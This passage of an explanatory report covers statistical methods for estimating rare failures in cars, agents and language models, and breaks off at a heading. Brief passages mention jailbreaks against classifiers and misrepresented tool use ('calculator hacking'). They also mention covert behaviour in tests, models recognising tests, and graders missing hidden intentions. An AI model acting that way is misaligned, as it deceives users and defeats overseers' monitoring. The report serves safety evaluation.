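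They also found diminishing returns in debugging, because the bugs that show up most often are removed first. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures when the 40th failure occurred, and 70 times when the 130th did. A repair can also introduce a new bug, so strictly speaking a program needs a long run without failures after its last change.

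Both papers concern hand-written software, but most of the argument considers only the program's inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to a neural network. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

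Some software is very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have justified full confidence in the switches before years of use in many places.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that engineers can test much faster than they operate. If a system makes one decision a month and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, engineers could in theory demonstrate the required reliability in 16 days. A triage model is closer to this than a flight computer is, since a hospital can feed it old patient records in bulk. But each record needs a known correct answer, and getting those answers usually takes the most time.

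### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same statistics to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

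That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths at all. The other two questions in the table allow for some:

| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
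| That the rate is 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is based on the roughly (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures an analyst must observe to know a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate, instead of 20%, would take 215 billion miles.

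Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they put cars on sale. They recommended supplementing test driving with simulation and other tests, running pilot projects, and changing regulations as evidence comes in. They warned that uncertainty would remain even with these measures.

Derek Jones criticised the report's assumptions as simplistic on a mailing list for system-safety engineers. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the report uses ordinary statistical inference, which assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. He thought the report's conclusion was correct for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. The assumption of no change is a strong one for cars that receive new software and move into new cities.

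### Waymo's mileage

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the figure in the first row. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, that distance would result in about three deaths.

Those miles were not free of deaths, however. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona newspaper report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. This death counts even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes people who die through somebody else's fault. If it was the only death in all those miles, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Any further deaths would raise that bound. Waymo's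 cars therefore haven't driven enough miles to show that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) also notes that the company lacks the miles to treat fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo groups them with deaths and reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. That implies about 58 expected crashes and about 3 actual ones. Even with so few actual crashes, the plausible range for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99% if the estimate of 58 is right.

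The comparison depends on a human crash figure that Waymo calculated itself from police reports, adding 32% to the human injury crashes to allow for unreported ones. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) lists further limits: the comparison leaves out motorways, the cities have almost no snow, and the method can't fully match the time of day. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics argue the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because ordinary traffic includes many old cars without it.

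An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

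If the cars avoid 95% of serious crashes, they probably avoid most fatal collisions of the ordinary kind too, since the same mistakes tend to cause both. But the injury rate could be a poor guide to the death rate if the cars have a rare fault that human drivers don't, such as misreading one unusual type of level crossing. A fault that killed somebody once in 200 million miles would have about a one-in-four chance of not having appeared yet. By itself it would add 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly half the human rate.

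Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers may take fewer miles than the billions Kalra and Paddock estimated, because their figures assume the cars are only slightly better. If the cars' death rate were 80% below the human rate of 2013, 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing at 95% confidence that they are safer. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 and at that pace would reach 580 million around the start of 2028. But the result would be an average over every version of the software since 2019, and the next update could still contain a fault that none of those miles revealed.

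### Importance sampling

In random testing, nearly all runs take place in conditions where nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling runs more of the tests in dangerous conditions and then corrects the result for this oversampling.

Let P(x) be the probability that condition x occurs in real use, and f(x) the probability that the system fails in that condition. The overall failure probability is the sum over all conditions:

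p = Σ P(x) f(x)

The method has four steps:

1. Choose another distribution, Q(x), in which dangerous conditions are more common. Q must give some chance to every condition that occurs in use and in which the system can fail.
2. Draw n conditions from Q and run the system once in each. Record cᵢ = 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Give each run the weight w(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ). A condition that Q makes ten times too common gets a weight of one tenth.
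4. Average the weighted failures:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ

The estimate is correct on average because Q cancels out. The expected value of each term is Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x), which equals Σ P(x) f(x), or p.

If a delivery robot meets ice on one trip in 1,000, and slides into the road on 2% of icy trips but never on dry ones, its true failure probability per trip is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000. A random test of 1,000 trips would include about one icy trip and have a 98% chance of showing no failure.

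Now let the tester make half of the 1,000 trips icy. Each icy trip gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 10 of the 500 icy trips end in failure, so the estimate is:

(10 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.00002

This is the correct answer. A random test would need about 500,000 trips to produce ten failures and reach the same precision.

The method can miss rare failures in conditions that the tester samples less often than they occur in real use. Suppose the robot also fails on one dry trip in 100,000, so the true failure probability is about 3 in 100,000. The 500 dry trips will almost certainly show no failure, so the tester reports 2 in 100,000, which is a third too low. If a dry failure does occur, its weight is 0.999/0.5, nearly 2, and the estimate jumps to about 200 in 100,000. The average over many repeated tests is still correct, but nearly every individual test gives too low a figure.

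Choosing Q well is therefore the hard part. In theory, the most precise estimate comes from making Q(x) proportional to P(x) × √f(x). The square root appears because chance affects the outcome even in a fixed condition. A condition in which the system fails one time in a hundred should be tested a tenth as often as an equally common one in which it always fails. But this choice of Q requires knowing f(x) for every condition, and a tester who knew that could calculate the overall failure probability directly from P and f.

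### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) found a way to approximate f(x). In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, they tested agents that had learned by trial and error in two simulations. One agent drove a racing car, and any collision with a wall counted as a catastrophic failure. The other controlled a humanoid body with 21 joint movements, and it failed if the head dropped below 0.7 metres. The testers could vary the shape of the track and the humanoid's starting pose.

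A neural network can learn to predict failures if it is trained on enough examples, but the trained humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 runs, and its entire training had taken 300,000. So Uesato and colleagues used records from training, when weaker versions of the same agent fell much more often. The records gave each run's starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. They left out the earliest stages, when agents fail at almost everything, and trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage. They then used the network to estimate how likely the finished agent was to fail from a given starting condition.

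The predictor only has to rank the conditions by difficulty, even if it gets the finished agent's failure rate wrong. A track with a very tight bend, for example, is probably harder than a gentle one for both weak and strong drivers.

To search for a failure, the program drew 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate a failure rate, it used importance sampling: it drew conditions at random, kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and weighted the results to correct for this selection.

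| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find one fall. Using the predictor cut this to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The estimation figures are the number of runs needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true rate.

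The efficiency gains were far smaller for estimation (14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid) than for the search (about 200-fold and 3,100-fold). A search can stop at one failure of any kind, but an estimate that misses some of the ways the agent fails will be too low, as the humanoid's was. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because they had measured the true rates separately with 5 million driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs, which nobody could do for a real car.

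They also compared the predictor with the simpler method of rerunning every condition that had caused a failure during training. On the humanoid, this was often much better than random testing, taking a median of 10,000 runs to find a fall. It found no falls for one of the five agents, so a developer who relied on it alone would have passed that agent. This happened because the agent had learned to handle those particular poses but not all similar ones.

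Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to look for the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, taken from different points in training. Random testing could not separate 36 of them even after 500,000 runs, because none of the 36 had fallen. The version selected using the predictor was more than three times as robust as the one selected by random testing. Robustness rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the most reliable.

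These results all come from simulations with failure rates of about one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. They don't show that the savings would be the same at one in a billion. Even a 34-fold saving would only reduce 3 billion hours to 88 million.

### Disturbances during a run

Uesato and colleagues' program chooses only how a run begins. Many failures depend on what happens later, such as a pedestrian who hesitates halfway across the road just as a sensor gives a bad reading. Adaptive stress testing searches over the whole sequence of events. At each moment of a simulated run, a search program picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. It receives a reward if the run ends in failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, usually the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. Over many runs, it learns to produce the most likely sequences that lead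 to failure.

Adaptive stress testing searches simulations for failures and penalizes unlikely events. Without the penalty, the search might make a pedestrian sprint into the side of a parked car, and engineers would learn little about the driving software. Aviation researchers used the method on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and found simulated encounters in which two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically even though the system was working. Engineers can study the plausible accidents the method finds, but it doesn't estimate how often such accidents happen.

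Rare-event simulation estimates the probability of a failure. One common version breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose a simulated car comes within ten metres of another at high speed in one run in ten. One in ten of those runs gets within three metres, one in ten of those within one metre, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. The probability of a collision is then (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The program restarts many runs from each stage, so it can measure every fraction with a moderate number of runs, without needing any single run to go from the start to a collision.

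Another version gradually shifts the sampling distribution towards dangerous conditions. In 2018 researchers applied this to simulated motorway traffic and estimated the crash rate 2 to 20 times faster than with random simulation.

These techniques work best with a graded measure of danger, such as the distance between two cars, because the program has to measure whether it is getting closer to an accident. Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no result for each run, so they judged that the classical techniques would not work well. Driving often provides a graded measure, but it is less clear what counts as "nearly a severe error" for a triage model. A score close to the cut-off might serve.

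### How the estimates go wrong

**The simulator may be wrong.** If the delivery robot slides on 2% of simulated icy trips but on 10% of real ones, its true failure rate is five times the estimate. More simulated runs only make the wrong estimate more precise. A search can also find failures that exist only in the simulator.

One remedy is to use the predictor to choose conditions and then test the real system in them. Uesato and colleagues designed their method for cases where each run is expensive, so a developer might be able to afford a few dozen well-chosen runs on a test track but not 100,000. This approach works better for finding failures than for measuring their rate, since estimating the rate still takes hundreds or thousands of runs.

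**The final system may fail in different ways from earlier versions.** Suppose early versions of the robot slid on ice, and the finished version handles ice well but mistakes deep puddles for flat pavement. A predictor trained on the early versions would rate puddles as safe, so the tests would include few of them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the final system's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. The danger is probably greatest when developers change a system's design or training data between versions.

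They suggest including some unfamiliar cases in the tests, so the humanoid's predictor gives higher risks to conditions unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it contains several failures, which at most doubles the number of tests. If n random tests find no failures, the rule of three only bounds the failure probability at about 3/n, and any claim that it is lower depends on the predictor having found the right conditions.

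**The test conditions may omit what happens in use.** Importance weights correct for the difference between Q and P, but not for errors in P itself. Distribution shift, such as the robot's move to an icier city, makes the estimate wrong. If the tester knows about the change, they can easily fix the estimate by reweighting the old runs. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that usually nobody knows how to translate a program's reliability from one environment to another.

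Reweighting cannot add a condition that the tests never included. If nobody thought to put street parades in the simulator, they have zero probability under P, however often they happen in reality. Deliberate attacks are missing for the same reason. Uesato and colleagues restricted their search to conditions that the agent could meet in training, so their failure rates don't measure how often the agent would fail against an opponent who designs a new kind of track.

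## Rare harmful outputs of language models

Testers looking for rare failures in a language model have to search its outputs as well as its inputs, because the model can give different answers to the same question. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model can therefore refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and comply the next time.

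### One in a million

A language model can get a million queries in a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the model gives an average of one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week, and about 26% of days have two or more.

Popular models handle far more traffic than this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts language model use at billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, the same model would give about 1,000 harmful answers daily. To have only a 1% chance of giving any harmful answer in a day, it would need a failure probability of about one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 billion test queries without a failure, equal to 300 days of traffic at that rate.

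Most harmful answers are not catastrophes. A thousand rude replies a day would embarrass a company, but one set of usable instructions for a weapon could contribute to many deaths. The calculation matters most for answers this dangerous, which developers train their models hardest to avoid. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this training makes undesirable answers so rare that tests rarely find them, though the public eventually will. As the training improves, developers can learn less about the remaining failures from a test of ordinary size.

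### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to predict how often a new model will misbehave is to try it on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. A language model grader then labels the new replies.

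Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content and lying about tool use. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For the model GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release. But the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the cases where a forecast is most useful.

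The largest prediction error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

Models can't easily recognise a replayed conversation as a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of the simulated traffic and nearly all of the traditional test material. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore behave better in traditional tests than in real use.

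The method still relies on counting failures in replayed conversations, so it can't find very rare ones. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial testing and separate analysis of tail risks.

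### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn from test queries that cause no visible failure. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the behaviour in question. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test might still have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000.

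Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest value rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so a small test can predict how high it will be in a much larger deployment. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
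3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: ln S = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back gives the forecast for the riskiest query: p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S falls in a straight line at high scores. They justified this choice by how well it fitted the data and by analogy with other regularities in language models, but did not prove that it holds.

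In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, so the forecast multiplies it by 5/6 at each further step:

| Queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
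|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | About 1 in 15,000 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | About 1 in 3,000 (forecast) |

If the tester had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the test would almost certainly have shown no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each substance and tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude. They used small samples of the queries to forecast the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

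In a broader test, researchers used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a deployment of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to elicit a harmful output. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

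A forecast within a factor of ten is imprecise but still useful. If a developer expects the riskiest query to produce a harmful output one time in 3,000, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 300 to one in 30,000. Even the lowest of these rates is a risk that the developer would not have known about from a test that found no harmful outputs.

The risk can also be high when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is again 63%.

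Measuring such small probabilities by repeated sampling would take a lot of computation. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. This leaves out every other way of conveying the same information, so they also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword. When the riskiest query had less than a 50% chance of producing the keyword in the test but more than 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

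These forecasts all assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption may hold fairly well for ordinary users. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the change in conversations from one release to the next would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4. But they studied fairly common behaviours among ordinary ChatGPT users. An attacker who sees one query fail will try a different kind, and Jones and colleagues did not test their method against such adaptation.

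They also never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. In the example above, extrapolating to a billion queries gives a forecast of about 2.1% for the riskiest query. If the first measurement had been one in 300,000 instead of one in a million, the forecast would be about 0.13%, or about one-sixteenth as large. The method relies on only ten such measurements.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

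Angell and colleagues studied how to measure the probability that a model answers a single request harmfully. They first showed that one answer can fail to reveal this risk. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks. Each model answered each request once by always choosing the most probable next token, then 10,000 times with random sampling. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

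| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232, or 74% of requests. A request counted if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the share of answers that were harmful could be much lower. The second column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly labelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of safe requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer. The large differences between models suggest that such mistakes don't explain all of the results, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

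Generating 10,000 answers to every request is slow, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, the reweighting method from the delivery robot's icy trips. They sampled answers from a modified copy of the model, which refuses less often than the original. They then weighted each harmful answer x by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is now the probability that the original model produces x and Q(x) is the probability that the copy does.

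The robot's tester had to know how common ice is, but someone testing a language model can calculate P and Q exactly, because each model gives the probability of every token it writes.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully one time in 10,000. A set of 500 ordinary samples has a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. If the copy answers harmfully half the time, 500 samples from it contain about 250 harmful answers. Their weights average 0.0002, so the estimated rate for the original model is (250 × 0.0002)/500, or one in 10,000.

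The copy must not be too unsafe. Angell and colleagues made it by adjusting the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A strong adjustment produces many harmful answers, but they may be ones the original would almost never write. Those answers then get weights close to zero, and the sample contains few of the harmful answers the original does give. To keep the two models similar, the researchers could blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or let the copy write only the beginning of an answer and the original write the rest.

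In theory, the best copy would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original writes them. Choosing that copy would require knowing the failures in advance, as with the robot, so Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to search for the closest approximation.

Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get the same results. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts. The advantage was greatest for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

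The researchers could check their estimates only for the less rare cases. When the true probability is one in 10,000, even 10,000 ordinary samples contain about one harmful answer on average, so sampling is an unreliable benchmark. Some published estimates are far lower, down to a few in a trillion, and have no independent check.

The wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. For one request to Phi-4, paraphrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer who tests only one wording of each request therefore learns little about how the model will respond to the public.

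Many wordings together are more informative than one. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% fairly accurately. The random split probably put paraphrases of the same requests into both groups, which would make this an easy test. Still, the two methods work well together, because importance sampling measures the risk of each query and extreme value theory uses those measurements to estimate the highest risk among a larger number of queries.

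The main practical obstacle is that a tester needs the model's internal parameters to make the less safe copy. A developer can therefore use the method on its own model, but an outside auditor of a closed model usually can't.

Comparing methods like these also requires a way to score estimates of tiny probabilities. If the true probability is one in a billion, the squared error is nearly the same for an estimate of one in 100,000 as for the correct estimate, while the logarithmic error is infinite for an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for such probabilities that stays finite at zero and lets the user penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

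### Training against rare failures

A developer who finds a rare failure can train the model on it. In adversarial training, people or programs attack the model, the developer adds the successful attacks to the training data, and the cycle repeats. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes an early attempt to reach very high reliability this way. Paul Christiano, who had defined a catastrophe as something a system must not do even once, proposed the project, and the research organisation Redwood Research carried it out.

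"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" used a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Any such continuation that the classifier let through counted as a "catastrophic failure".

Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. They then attacked it in three rounds, and added each round's examples to the training data:

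1. Contractors wrote stories by hand that contained an injury but fooled the classifier.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those stories, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

The classifier's failures became harder to find after adversarial training. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a new failure before the training and 26 minutes after it. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes.

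On ordinary stories, however, the researchers saw no improvement. In a test of about 100,000 excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of these. The test was too small to show a modest change either way, since halving the true miss rate would have reduced the expected number of misses from about two to one.

Much of the classifier's reliability came from a very strict cut-off. It rejected any continuation that it rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, which removed around a quarter of harmless excerpts. Readers barely noticed a loss of quality because the story generator could write another sentence. A triage system couldn't use this approach because it has to deal with every patient.

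Redwood's researchers later acknowledged that the project had fallen well short of its aim, a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as anyone could tell. They also regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher had produced a story with a graphic death that the final classifier rated only 0.1% likely to contain an injury.

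The researchers suggested several reasons. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as injuries that were only implied, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The researchers had also updated the classifier only once during the final round of attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. They suspected that it had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries. If so, its safety improved less than the doubled search time suggests.

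The task was also a poor stand-in for some dangers. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the story, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. Redwood was more concerned about catastrophes that require skill, such as a model breaking into a computer system, and those failures become more dangerous as models become more capable. The researchers did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, because better execution might have produced a better result.

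### Newer classifiers and training methods

Classifiers have improved considerably since 2022. In early 2025 Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers, which screen both the queries sent to a language model and its answers. Developers write a list of permitted and forbidden content and use a language model to generate training examples from it. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked on most of the forbidden questions.

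The prototype refused too many harmless queries. An improved version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In a public challenge that February, however, one participant found a jailbreak that worked on all the questions. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that needed less computation and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

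These results are much better than Redwood's, on a far more realistic task. But hours of failed attacks measure how much effort an attacker needs. They don't give the probability of failure per query, and they provide little evidence about whether an unusual but innocent query will lead to a harmful answer.

Training has also reduced some harmful behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported training a model to reason, before it acts, about written rules against covert behaviour, such as hiding information from a user. In tests designed to provoke covert behaviour, the rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the drop. Even if the whole drop is real, a rate of 0.4% means 4,000 cases per million such situations, though real use would rarely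 provoke covert behaviour as strongly as the tests did.

### Long sequences of actions

The estimates above concern single answers or choices, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions on one task. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to tidy its patient records. The agent deletes old backups to free space, merges files that look like duplicates, and runs a script that overwrites the originals. Together, these actions destroy records that nobody can recover, but a judge who looked at them one at a time could label each one harmless.

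Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending their method to several turns, but they did not test it. The formula multiplies the weights P/Q from every turn, so over many turns a few runs would determine the whole estimate. Over 100 turns, for example, a run with a weight of 1.1 at each turn ends with a total weight of about 14,000, while a run with 0.9 at each turn ends with about 0.00003.

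Agents also change the world, and testers can't safely run an untested agent on real systems. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests for customer-service agents. The tests ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls. Any tool that would change a record was a fake that returned an invented response, so the tests could not show what happens when an agent's changes persist or have side effects.

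OpenAI tried to make simulated sessions more realistic. Using 120,000 of its employees' sessions with a coding agent, it had a language model imitate the tools and gave that model the original session, the code repository and a database of past tool responses. Another model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time without this extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, about what guessing would give. A simulation that looks realistic in typical sessions can still get a rare tool failure wrong.

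### Judges that mislabel outputs

Every method in this section relies on a judge, either a person or a program, to decide which outputs are harmful. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the judge will raise about 100 false alarms for each harmful answer. The raw count would then overstate the rate of harmful answers by a factor of about 100, but human reviewers could easily correct it by checking the flagged answers.

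Harm that the judge misses is harder to detect because nobody reviews the answers it passes. Importance sampling doesn't help, since an answer the judge wrongly passes adds nothing to the estimate, however often it is sampled. Comparing forecasts with later results may not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so if a grader missed the same kind of harm both times, the forecast could match the later measurement even though both were too low.

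Harmful outputs may become harder to detect as models become more capable. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model could produce harmful outputs that its judge fails to detect. OpenAI's graders rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and the company says these graders may miss some misbehaviour if future models reason less legibly or hide their intentions.

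A developer can have people check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. But if they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about one in 1,000 are harmful. They would have to read three million to show that the rate is below one in a million.

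## Failures shared across many systems

A systemic failure affects many systems or users at once, or spreads from one system to others. Two hundred hospitals using the same faulty triage model would be an example of the first kind. The term is broader than "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act.

### Why individual failure rates are not enough

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI triage and each has a 1% chance of a failure on any given day. On average, one hospital fails per day (100 × 0.01). The average is the same whether the hospitals use 100 unrelated models or one shared model, because correlation doesn't affect an expected value. But it does affect how the failures cluster:

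| | 100 unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance per day that ten or more hospitals fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance per day that all 100 fail | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The second column shows the case where the shared model always fails everywhere at the same time. All 100 hospitals then have a failure together about once every three months, which would effectively never happen with unrelated models.

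On most days the shared model looks safer than unrelated models would. An inspector who watched the hospitals for a month would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If the models were unrelated, the inspector would expect to see about 30.

The clustering matters because harm often grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose the region can absorb the patients of five failed hospitals, and each further failure leaves one hospital's patients without care. The shared model would leave the patients of 0.95 hospitals without care on an average day, about 1,500 times the 0.0006 expected with unrelated models. A regulator who tested each hospital's system separately would give both arrangements the same score.

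### The beta-factor model

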